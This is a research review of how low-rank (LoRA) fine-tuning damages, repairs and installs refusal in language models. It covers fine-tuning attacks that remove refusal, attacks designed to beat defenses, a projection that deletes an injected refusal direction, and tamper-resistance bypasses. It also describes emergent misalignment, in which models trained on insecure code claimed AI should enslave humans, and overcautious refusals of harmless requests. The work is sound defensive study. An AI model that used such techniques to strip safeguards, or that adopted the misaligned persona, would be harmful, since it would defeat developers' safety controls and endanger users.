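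SaLoRA performs much worse when the fine-tuning data includes harmful examples than when it is harmless. With 5% harmful data, SaLoRA cut the attack success rate on Llama only from 60.6% to 40.6%. On Gemma, the rate was 54.6% with SaLoRA and 48.9% with ordinary LoRA. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used 64 safety examples for SaLoRA instead of about 300, which may have weakened it. Blocking 32 directions seems to prevent accidental damage, but it leaves thousands of others through which training on harmful examples can teach the model to comply.

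### Adding a repair to two layers

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (*SLDR*, October 2026) leave the harmful update in place and add a second adapter to counteract it, a method they call selective layer recovery. To choose where to put the adapter, they scale each layer's weights in the original model up and down by 10% or 20% and count how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. They pick the layer where scaling up increases refusals most and the layer where scaling up reduces them most. In Llama 3.1 8B, these are layers 13 and 12. They then train the adapter on only those two layers, using 100 harmful prompts with safe answers.

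The system switches the adapter on only when a request's hidden state is closer to stored examples of harmful prompts than to stored examples of harmless ones.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on movie-review classification, with up to 20% harmful data. On average, the repair cut the share of unsafe answers from 11.54% to 0.08%, while accuracy barely changed, from 92.39% to 92.32%. The switch accounts for much of the preserved accuracy. On news classification, accuracy was 84.3% with the switch and 72.7% with the adapter always on.

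The choice of layers mattered less. In Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning left 49.4% of answers unsafe. An adapter on the two chosen layers reduced this to 0.1%, and one on all the other layers reduced it to 0.2%. In Qwen 2.5, the same three figures were 3.2%, 0.2% and 0.9%. These results are weak evidence that refusal broke in those two layers, and they fit the earlier finding that a few safety examples restore refusal quickly.

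The repair did little against harmful requests translated into Zulu. With it, 61.5% of answers were unsafe, compared with 66.8% without any defense. The repair's training prompts and stored examples probably didn't prepare it for such requests.

### Trimming the strongest directions

Lee and colleagues tested a simpler repair that needs neither a base model nor safety examples. They used singular value decomposition to split each matrix's update into components, then deleted those with the largest singular values. They first tried this on rank-16 adapters covering the four attention matrices, trained for three epochs (passes through the data) on 5 to 100 harmful examples. The table gives the refusal rate after the repair for each attack that had removed refusal.

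| Model | Two random directions removed | Top one removed | Top two removed | Top four removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00–0.14 | 0.04–0.98 | 0.76–1.00 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.00–0.06 | 0.94–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.00–0.26 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00–0.26 | 0.88–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Removing the top two directions restored refusal to between 0.76 and 1.00, while removing two random ones never raised it above 0.26. The repaired models did not become overcautious. In 12 of these runs, they refused an average of 0.8% of harmless test prompts, compared with 3.5% for the original models.

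The random control is weaker than it looks because random directions hold much less of the update than the top ones. An update's energy is the sum of its squared singular values. If a rank-16 update has singular values of 4 and 3 followed by fourteen 1s, the top two directions hold 25/39, or 64%, of its energy. In Llama adapters trained the same way on 100 harmful examples, the top two held about 69%. Two of the sixteen directions picked at random would hold 12.5% on average. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the top directions are special or whether removing that much of any update would restore refusal.

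Trimming restored less refusal after ordinary changes to training. On Llama, Lee and colleagues measured relative repair, the refusal rate after trimming divided by the original model's rate. It fell from 0.99 to 0.74 when the adapter covered all seven matrices, and to 0.35 when such an adapter was trained for eight epochs instead of three. The next table shows how the seven-matrix adapters changed as training continued. The "size left" column is a rough estimate, calculated from the two columns before it as size × √(1 − top-two share).

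| Epochs | Size of update | Top-two share of energy | Size left after trimming | Refusal after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.504 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.323 | 0.548 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.465 | 0.590 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.614 | 0.601 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.697 | 0.605 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The whole update grew with training, so what remained after trimming was about three times as large after eight epochs as after one. This happened even though the energy became more concentrated, which should have made trimming more effective. Most likely, the weaker directions also damage refusal but are too small to matter in a short run.

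An attacker who knew of the repair defeated it, leaving refusal at 0.00 after trimming.

### A warning that missed most failures

Trimming would still be useful if developers could tell in advance when it would fail. Lee and colleagues built a detector from the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share an update's energy:

participation ratio = (Σs²)² / Σs⁴

Here, s runs over the singular values. The ratio is 4.3 for the concentrated update above and 16 for the even one. Dividing by the rank gives scores of 0.27 and 1. The researchers scored 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama and set the alarm threshold at 0.546, aiming to flag no more than 5% of them.

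They then tested 26 adapters that had removed refusal. In 14 cases, trimming failed to restore refusal to at least 80% of its original level. The detector flagged only 3 of these, all from the attacker who knew of the repair. Ten of the 11 missed failures were ordinary training runs, and all 11 scored between 0.30 and 0.37, well within the harmless range. The table above helps explain the misses, since longer training made trimming fail while concentrating the energy further, and a detector that flags unusually even updates could not catch that.

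### Projection compared with plain shrinking

Lee and colleagues also ran a projection modeled on Safe LoRA, with slightly different scaling. Applying it to every matrix shrank the update to 8% to 17% of its original size. An update that small might do little harm whatever its direction, so they added a control that scaled each matrix's update down to the same size as the projected one without changing its direction. These are the refusal rates on Llama-3.1-8B.

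| Attack | Projection | Shrinking only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, seven matrices, five epochs | 0.88–0.96 | 0.48–0.78 |
| Ordinary, attention matrices, three epochs | 0.80–0.94 | 0.28–0.70 |
| First informed attack | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Second informed attack | 0.92–0.94 | 0.92–0.94 |

The direction of the projection clearly helped against ordinary attacks, but plain shrinking did just as well against the informed ones. Both informed attacks were designed to beat trimming, so the high rates in the last two rows don't show that projection would work against an attacker who prepared for projection. Hsu and colleagues warn that publishing their method may help attackers get around it.

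The other repairs also need to be compared with simply shrinking the update. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared CSULoRA with five alternatives but not with this control, so some of CSULoRA's advantage could come from making the update smaller.

The threshold also made a large difference. At 0.5, projection restored refusal to at most 0.04 after the ordinary attacks. At 0.7, refusal reached 0.52 to 0.80 after the first attack but only 0.06 to 0.12 after the second. This supports the complaint about Safe LoRA's settings and may explain why Safe LoRA had no effect on Llama 3.2 3B at the default threshold.

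### What the repair costs

A repair is useful only if the model keeps what the customer trained it to do. Lee and colleagues tested whether trimming meets this condition on nine datasets of 100 examples, with 5%, 15% or 35% harmful data and the rest from an ordinary task. Removing the top four directions restored refusal to at least 0.98 every time. Removing one or two was often enough, but neither the participation ratio nor the top-two share of energy predicted how many had to be removed from a given adapter.

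To measure how much of the improvement from fine-tuning the repair would undo, they removed only as many directions as each adapter needed. The repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in the probability they gave to reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in overlap with the reference text when they wrote their own answers. The 28% figure is probably closer to what customers would notice, because they use the answers a model writes, but it rests on just 50 answers per model. It is also far below the 95% that Safe LoRA kept on dialogue summaries, where Hsu and colleagues had ten times as many ordinary examples and changed only about a tenth of the adapted layers.

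## Safety that was itself installed with a low-rank update

In most of the experiments so far, low-rank updates damaged refusals a model already had. Developers can also use LoRA to teach a model to refuse, which raises the question of how much further training those refusals survive.

### Detaching and merging

A safety adapter that comes in a separate file offers no protection against users who don't want it, because they can leave it out. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still keep the adapter separate, because its customers never handle the files.

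If the developer merges the adapter into the model and publishes only the result, users have no separate file to leave out, and nothing in the merged weights marks which part came from the adapter. But developers often start from a public model, and then anyone can download that model without the added refusals. Merging prevents this only if the starting weights stay private, and even then an attacker can fine-tune the merged model like any other.

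In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) rely on adapters being easy to add and remove. They weaken an aligned model's safety, train an adapter that restores it, and keep the adapter only in the layers that respond most selectively to harmful prompts. A developer can then add the same adapter to any fine-tuned version of that model and use a few safety examples to train just one number per layer, which sets the adapter's strength there.

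Across five models and four tasks, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate by 7.7 percentage points, and the adapter then lowered it by 11.5. Task accuracy barely changed on average. The benefit was smaller for Llama 3 8B, at 3 to 8 points depending on the task. Because developers attach the adapter after fine-tuning, it doesn't have to survive that training. The method suits a company that maintains its own models, but it doesn't stop a user who wants the model to comply.

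### A rank-one adapter for reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often reason worse after they are trained to refuse harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether LoRA avoids this loss. They used three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Each training example paired a harmful request with a one-line thought and a refusal. Their standard adapter had rank 1 and covered only the MLP matrices.

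On 310 harmful requests, the LoRA models were about as safe as the fully fine-tuned ones. They also stayed close to their original accuracy in competition mathematics, science and programming, while the fully fine-tuned models did worse. LoRA slightly lowered accuracy in a few cases, such as the 14B model's programming.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the adapter on the 14B model to see how small it could be:

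- Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning in mathematics, and close to the best in science.
- Adapting only the MLP's up matrix worked about as well as adapting all three MLP matrices, and better in programming. Adapting only the down matrix was noticeably worse.
- Adapting 16 middle layers out of 48 worked nearly as well as adapting all of them. Sixteen early or late layers gave worse results.

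Using the same learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods weakens the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning usually needs a much lower rate than LoRA, so the fully fine-tuned models may have lost some reasoning ability because their training steps were too large. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also report that these models often refused programming problems. Part of the measured loss was therefore unnecessary refusal, which is easier to fix than lost ability.

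They explain LoRA's advantage with a simplified linear model that learns a base task and then a second task. Suppose the second task needs an update of rank k and the developer chooses a larger rank r. The loss on the base task is then at most about

C × (r − k) / d

Here C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the base task completely, and d is the stable rank of the base task's weights. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared, so it measures how many directions the weights are spread across. If the rank is 2 higher than necessary, the model loses at most about 2% of C when d is 100, but could lose half of C when d is 4.

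The theory predicts that LoRA will protect complex abilities such as reasoning better than simple ones. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught refusal to a 1.5-billion-weight model without special reasoning training, LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and the model's other abilities. This result is consistent with the theory, but the model was also much smaller, and they assumed, without measuring, that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning.

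The same formula gives little assurance that refusal will survive later fine-tuning. If refusal depends on roughly one direction, d is about 1, and a later update with one more rank than it needs could erase refusal entirely without exceeding the bound. This would also apply to refusal learned through full fine-tuning, if that depends on one direction too. However, the formula gives only an upper limit for a very simple model, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test how later fine-tuning affects their models' refusals.

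### Refusal training on three chat models

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on chat models, using better-matched learning rates (0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for LoRA). They trained on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. The LoRA adapters had rank 8 and changed the attention and MLP matrices. For full fine-tuning, they also tried adding 12,000 ordinary examples to preserve general ability.

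The table gives results in percent. The first two columns are attack success rates on two sets of jailbreak prompts, as judged by Llama Guard.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | SG-Bench | MMLU | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 40.1 | 36.6 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Full, safety data | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.3 | 2.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.8 | 0.9 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
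| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 18.3 | 10.8 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Full, safety data | 0.1 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Full, mixed data | 15.3 | 3.2 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety data | 0.5 | 0.1 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 56.7 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| Full, safety data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 29.4 | 5.2 | 55.5 | 14.4 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.2 | 0.1 | 53.4 | 12.6 |

LoRA gave the best balance between safety and capability. It made Llama almost as safe as full fine-tuning did and lowered its score on the MMLU exam by about one point.

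The fully fine-tuned Llama model scored 9.3% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the score. The model was probably refusing to answer questions. Mou and colleagues found that these models often refused harmless instructions, and they counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right letter, so a refusal was marked wrong.

With preference training, LoRA produced smaller safety gains than full fine-tuning on safety data in all three models. On Mistral, the WildJailbreak rate was still 40.0% with LoRA, compared with 0.1% for full fine-tuning, though the fully fine-tuned model had also stopped giving usable exam answers. This suggests that LoRA sometimes acts as a weaker version of the same training, with less benefit and less damage.

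### Whether the safety update stays out of the way

Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA puts safety in directions that the rest of the model hardly uses. For each matrix, they compared the eight strongest input directions of the update with the eight strongest of the original weights. The largest cosine similarity between the two sets was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

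If that account is right, the safety behavior could last longer, because later training on ordinary tasks might not change the safety directions. But the measurement is weak evidence for the account. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, and the largest of 64 such values would be around 0.04. An update can therefore score below 0.1 without specifically avoiding the eight strongest directions of the original matrices. Those matrices also have thousands of other directions, and ordinary tasks may depend on many of them.

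Mou and colleagues tested one kind of later training, which was further safety training. They split the jailbreak data into three groups by type of attack and trained on them one after another. On Llama, the WildJailbreak rate fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, and the MMLU score dropped by less than a point. Later rounds of safety training therefore did not undo the earlier ones, which is useful for developers who patch a model repeatedly. But each round taught more of the same behavior, and the study did not test later fine-tuning on harmless tasks or harmful examples.

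### Injecting refusal with a formula

A third way to add safety needs no gradient training at all. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, reversed the edit that Arditi and colleagues had used to remove refusal. They found the refusal direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then changed every matrix that writes to the hidden state:

W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

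Here s is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. If W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 0), then w̄ is (2, 1). With s = (1, 0) and α = 0.1, the first row becomes (1.2, 2.1) and the second stays the same. The change has rank one, like the smallest LoRA update, but it is computed from a formula instead of trained.

For an input x, the edit adds α(w̄ · x) to the output along s. Here w̄ · x is the average of the numbers in the matrix's original output, so the edit pushes toward refusal when that average is positive and away from refusal when it is negative. Abu Shairah and colleagues justify the formula by its effect on an average input, and in practice the edit usually increased refusal. For example, it raised Yi 6B's refusal rate from 81.3% to 99.5%.

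They then tested durability on Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on Dolly's harmless instructions with a rank-32 adapter. Training lasted 3,000 steps of eight examples each, about one and a half passes through the data. Some runs used Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues' projection repair. They used Llama Guard to judge answers to 550 harmful requests.

| Treatment, in order | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|
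| None | 99.8 |
| LoRA | 82.7 |
| Injection, then LoRA | 98.6 |
| LoRA, then injection | 85.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 95.5 |
| Injection, then Safe LoRA | 100.0 |
| Safe LoRA, then injection | 98.9 |

The fine-tuned model failed to refuse about 95 of the 550 requests without the injection, about 8 when the injection came before fine-tuning, and about 80 when it came after. This is the clearest sign so far that a rank-one safety change can survive a substantial amount of harmless training.

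Before fine-tuning, the injection had shown almost no benefit, raising refusal on these requests only from 99.8% to 100%, a difference of one request. It may have made the model more confident in refusing, so that the model could lose some confidence and still refuse. Abu Shairah and colleagues instead suggest that the injection moved the weights to a region where refusal is more stable, but refusal rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

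The table also doesn't show how well each model learned from Dolly or how often it refused harmless requests afterward. An injection that made the model overcautious or interfered with the new training could have produced the same refusal rates.

Injecting refusal after fine-tuning worked much better in another experiment. Abu Shairah and colleagues used models from the Dolphin series, which its developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. To find the refusal direction, the researchers gave the models a system prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests. Injecting that direction raised the refusal rate of an 8-billion-weight Llama version from 65.8% to 100%, measured without the system prompt. In a 3-billion-weight Qwen version, the rate rose from 50.0% to 86.0%, but it fell to 33.6% when the researchers searched for the direction without the system prompt. The poor result for late injection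 on Llama 2 may therefore have more to do with finding a good direction than with any limit on what a rank-one edit can restore.

The injection has an obvious weakness against deliberate editing. To remove refusal, an attacker can multiply each matrix by I − ssᵀ, which deletes everything the matrix writes along s. Since s has length 1,

(I − ssᵀ)(W + α s w̄ᵀ) = (I − ssᵀ)W

If an attacker finds the same direction and removes it, the injected term disappears, however large α was, and the attacker ends up with exactly the weights they would have had without the injection. Abu Shairah and colleagues recommend using the injection alongside other defenses.

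### Circuit breakers

Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses LoRA to disrupt the hidden states behind a harmful answer instead of teaching the model to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's two training goals: the adapted model's hidden states should match the original model's on harmless text and be perpendicular to them on harmful text. Later layers then no longer receive the information they need to continue the harmful answer.

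Circuit breakers did well against jailbreak prompts but poorly against fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) tested several versions of Llama 3 8B against five fine-tuning attacks. Afterward, the average attack success rate was 84.8% for the model with circuit breakers and 72.5% for the ordinary model, so the circuit breakers had given no lasting protection.

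O'Brien and colleagues found that harmless training could undo circuit breaking too. They used circuit breaking to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons, with adapters at six layers of a 6.9-billion-weight model. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly brought the knowledge back. They also cite earlier benchmarking in which circuit breaking resisted tampering better than the other methods tested, but this mostly shows how poorly those methods resisted it.

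These failures don't show that LoRA was the cause. Tamirisa and colleagues also tested RepNoise and R2D2, two defenses that work differently, and attack success after fine-tuning was 74.5% and 78.3%, respectively. Those defenses were applied to different base models, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Training the same circuit-breaking objective with full fine-tuning would test whether the adapter was the weak point.

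### The comparison that would settle it

None of these experiments shows whether refusal is less durable when LoRA installs it than when full fine-tuning does. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, and Mou and colleagues, installed the same refusals with both methods but did not then fine-tune the models on harmless or harmful data. The tests of circuit breaking and rank-one injection did include later training, but they had no fully fine-tuned version of the same safeguard for comparison.

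A matched experiment would be fairly cheap on a model with 7 or 8 billion weights:

1. Take one model that rarely refuses and teach copies of it the same refusals, some with LoRA and some with full fine-tuning. Tune the learning rate separately for each method and repeat each run several times.
2. Choose pairs that refuse equally often on harmful and harmless requests and have similar exam scores. Match the probability they give to refusals as well, since two models can both refuse everything and still differ in how firmly they do it.
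3. Merge the adapters, so that nobody can remove the safety training by leaving out a file.
4. Give every model the same later training, first on harmless data and then, in separate runs, on harmful data. Use both LoRA and full fine-tuning for this step, and record how many examples it takes to halve the refusal rate.

The second step matters because models that refuse nearly 100% of the time can still differ in how durable their refusal is. For example, Guo and colleagues' two safety-trained Llama models both started with an attack success rate of zero, but the same harmless training reduced their refusal by quite different amounts.

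To separate the effect of rank from other differences between the methods, a researcher could keep only the strongest directions of the full fine-tuning update and test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If it does, but loses refusal faster than the model with the complete update under the same later training, then concentrating safety in a few directions makes it easier to remove. If refusal lasts equally long in both models, developers could use LoRA for safety training without giving up durability.

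### Training against simulated attacks

Some researchers have tried to make safeguards last by design. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, which starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats three steps:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become, and compute the gradient that would make it safer.
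3. Apply that gradient to the original model, along with a second one that preserves its ordinary abilities.

The third step is an approximation because the gradient is computed for the attacked copy, not the original. The aim is to find weights from which an attack makes little progress.

The result depended heavily on what the second step measured. When the researchers tried to raise the attacker's training loss, the model learned to make the loss jump during the first few steps, but the attack then recovered. Training the copy to be as uncertain as possible about weapons-related text eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step.

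Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The next table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%. RMU is an earlier method for suppressing knowledge.

| Safeguard | Other subjects, before attack | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
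| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

TAR stopped attackers from recovering most of the suppressed knowledge, but it lowered the model's scores in other subjects by nearly 13 points. Its protection was also less consistent against attacks that used LoRA or similarly restricted updates than against full fine-tuning.

The gain was much smaller for refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it, and the model's conversation quality score had fallen from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. With a success rate still that high, it is a stretch to call this a lasting refusal safeguard.

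Later tests of the method were less favorable. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first released in December 2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues examined several safeguards of this kind and warned against relying on them in their current state. They recommend that researchers claim durability only against precisely defined attacks. O'Brien and colleagues, summarizing this and another re-evaluation, write that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged both the model's fluency and its unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of their own comparison partly for these reasons.

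An attacker may not need to train the model, since Kuo and colleagues bypassed TAR with methods that take less compute than training. In their strongest result on AdvBench, the attack success rate against TAR rose from 4% to 62%, compared with 99% against an ordinary Llama model. TAR still gave some protection, but *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard for models with public weights.

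### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues got much more durable results by removing documents related to biological threats before training. They then trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the collection. A more selective version, used in the final phase of training, passed such documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

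Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard test of biothreat-related knowledge, so a model can do well without knowing much. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version that scored each answer separately. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on biothreat questions and about as well on other subjects.

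They then attacked the models by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The attacks ran for about 10,000 steps, roughly 20 times as long as TAR's standard attacks. Two runs used full fine-tuning and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than models with circuit breakers, and training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores.

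The likely reason is that the attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of unlocking information it already contains. That takes more data, but it is possible. The attack used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training, so a determined group could train on much more.

Filtering also provides a different kind of safety from refusal. A filtered model may lack the information to help with a weapon even if it doesn't refuse. Developers can't add this protection to a finished model with an adapter, and it doesn't protect against requests that need only common knowledge, such as a request to write a threatening letter.

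O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats to the final phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the false documents made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

Filtering didn't stop models from answering biothreat questions well when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breakers, a low-rank safeguard, largely prevented this. But every model tested, including those with both defenses, failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage.

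## How the rank of an update affects the spread of misbehavior

Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave in ways that its training data never showed. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. For example, some generated text claiming that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

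Each training example paired an ordinary coding request with an answer that contained an undisclosed vulnerability. According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2026), GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after this training. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, up from 0%. *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the broad misbehavior did not appear when the data included a harmless reason for the flaws, such as a lesson on security.

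This differs from the loss of refusal after benign fine-tuning because the model gives harmful answers to harmless questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) also gave such models the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and saw no strong sign of misalignment. A safety test that only counts refusals could therefore miss the problem.

### The same data with a small update and a full one

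Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, used the same insecure-code data throughout while varying how much of the model could change. They trained the base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Each run started from the same weights and made one pass through 6,000 insecure answers or, as a control, 6,000 secure answers to the same requests. Some runs updated every weight, and others used LoRA at rank 32 on all the linear layers.

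They then asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code and collected at least 800 answers. A judge model scored every answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. They kept incoherent answers in the total, which gives lower rates than in studies that leave them out.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after training on insecure code, and how much higher each rate was than the rate for the secure-code control. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

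| Starting model | LoRA | LoRA, excess over control | Full | Full, excess over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant version | 3.41 | 3.31 (0.84 to 6.28) | 0.34 | 0.16 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Base version | 1.84 | 1.41 (0.47 to 2.78) | 0.06 | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.16) |

Out of 800 answers, 3.41% is about 27 answers and 0.34% is about 3. The judge disagreed with GPT-4o on 2.2% of a sample of 678 answers, which is not much smaller than the effect. But the same judge scored the controls, so its errors probably don't explain the difference. The contrast also appeared across four training runs of each kind.

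A model trained on code sometimes answers an ordinary question with code, which could hide misalignment. To check for this, Drake and Eberstadt asked the fully fine-tuned coding version of the model to reason step by step in words. The share of prose answers rose from 26% to about 90%, but no more than 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

A poor choice of learning rate is unlikely to explain the main result. Drake and Eberstadt used a rate of 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. At the tenfold ratio that Thinking Machines found best, the LoRA rate would have been 0.0002. But Drake and Eberstadt used rank-stabilized LoRA, which multiplies BA by α/√r instead of α/r. With α = 64 and r = 32, the multiplier is 11.3, whereas it would have been 1 at that rank in the Thinking Machines experiments. Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA runs therefore started about as fast as ordinary LoRA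 runs would have at a rate of 0.00011, which is between five and six times the rate for full fine-tuning. In addition, at most 1.6% of the coherent prose was misaligned after full fine-tuning at rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and for up to three epochs.

Drake and Eberstadt also trained the model on insecure code at four different ranks.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, % of all answers | Misaligned, % of coherent prose | Insecure code, % | Coherent, % |
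|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 79 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 86 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 92 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 93 |

Misalignment fell steadily as rank rose. This comparison across ranks is weaker evidence than the main comparison because it has only one training run at each rank. With rank-stabilized scaling, raising the rank also makes the first training steps larger. If α and the learning rate stay fixed, those steps are about eight times (√64) as large at rank 64 as at rank 1. Repeating the runs with a learning rate tuned for each rank would separate the effect of rank from the effect of step size.

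### Movement along a persona direction

Earlier research had found a direction in models' hidden states that is associated with misaligned behavior, often called a misaligned persona. Drake and Eberstadt estimated it by averaging the hidden states for misaligned answers and subtracting the average for aligned ones. Call this direction P. They then measured how fine-tuning moved the model's hidden states on a fixed set of prompts:

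Δ = average hidden state after fine-tuning − average hidden state before

cosine = (Δ · P) / (‖Δ‖ ‖P‖)

A positive cosine between the drift Δ and P means the model moved toward the persona, and a negative one means it moved away. At rank 1, Δ had a length of about 88 and a component of 15.1 along P, so the cosine was 0.17. The cosine fell to 0.11 at rank 32 and 0.05 at rank 64. After full fine-tuning, Δ had a length of about 154 and a component of −16.1 along P, so the cosine was −0.10. For random directions, the cosine was about zero.

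Movement along P is a small part of the whole change, accounting for only about 3% of the squared length of Δ even at rank 1. But this direction does affect behavior. When Drake and Eberstadt took it from one model and added it to another that shared only the pretraining, 2.8% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction. In a model misaligned by full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, deleting the model's own persona direction in a band of layers cut the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while deleting a random direction had no such effect.

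The sign reversal suggests that full fine-tuning differs from LoRA in more than rank. To test whether the full update contained a hidden movement toward the persona, Drake and Eberstadt kept only its strongest directions. The cosine was still negative, at about −0.12 with one direction left and −0.08 with 32. No more than 0.75% of the model's answers were misaligned at any of the eight points tested during training, so the model did not seem to adopt the persona early and lose it later.

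The reason the sign reverses is less clear. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a full update has enough freedom to learn the coding task separately, without the persona. That would explain a cosine near zero, but not a negative one. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the assistant model away from the persona, with an average cosine of −0.065 over four runs, compared with −0.073 for insecure code. The reversal therefore seems to be a general effect of full fine-tuning on code in this model. One possibility is that P partly captures the difference between prose and code, and full fine-tuning made the model write far more code. Measuring the same cosine after full fine-tuning on harmless prose would help test this.

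The positive movement under LoRA is more specific to the insecure data, because secure code gave a cosine of about zero. Drake and Eberstadt estimated P from LoRA models trained on insecure code, which makes a positive result more likely for similar models. However, the difference between insecure and secure code appeared in all five LoRA training runs.

### Whether a small update lacks room

Drake and Eberstadt explain the LoRA result as a shortcut in which training strengthens a broad persona already in the model, making insecure code somewhat more likely. In their account, training takes this shortcut because a small update has too little capacity to encode a narrow rule about code. A full update can encode that rule without changing the persona.

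One experiment tested whether the persona helps with the training task by moving the model's hidden states slightly along the persona direction P and measuring the change in training loss. Before fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was −0.52 along P and about zero along a random direction, so moving toward the persona made the insecure answers more likely. After full fine-tuning, the slope along P was only −0.004. However, the slope along P before fine-tuning was also −0.37 on secure code, so about 70% of the original benefit was unrelated to the security flaws.

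An intervention during training gives better support for the shortcut. Drake and Eberstadt deleted the persona direction from the hidden states while LoRA trained on insecure code, then tested the model without the deletion. 1.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.4% when they deleted a random direction. In another experiment, they described the insecure code in the training prompts as a legitimate security exercise. This reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero, but the model also learned less of the narrow habit, as the share of its code that was insecure fell from 27.8% to 9.7%. Each experiment used one training run.

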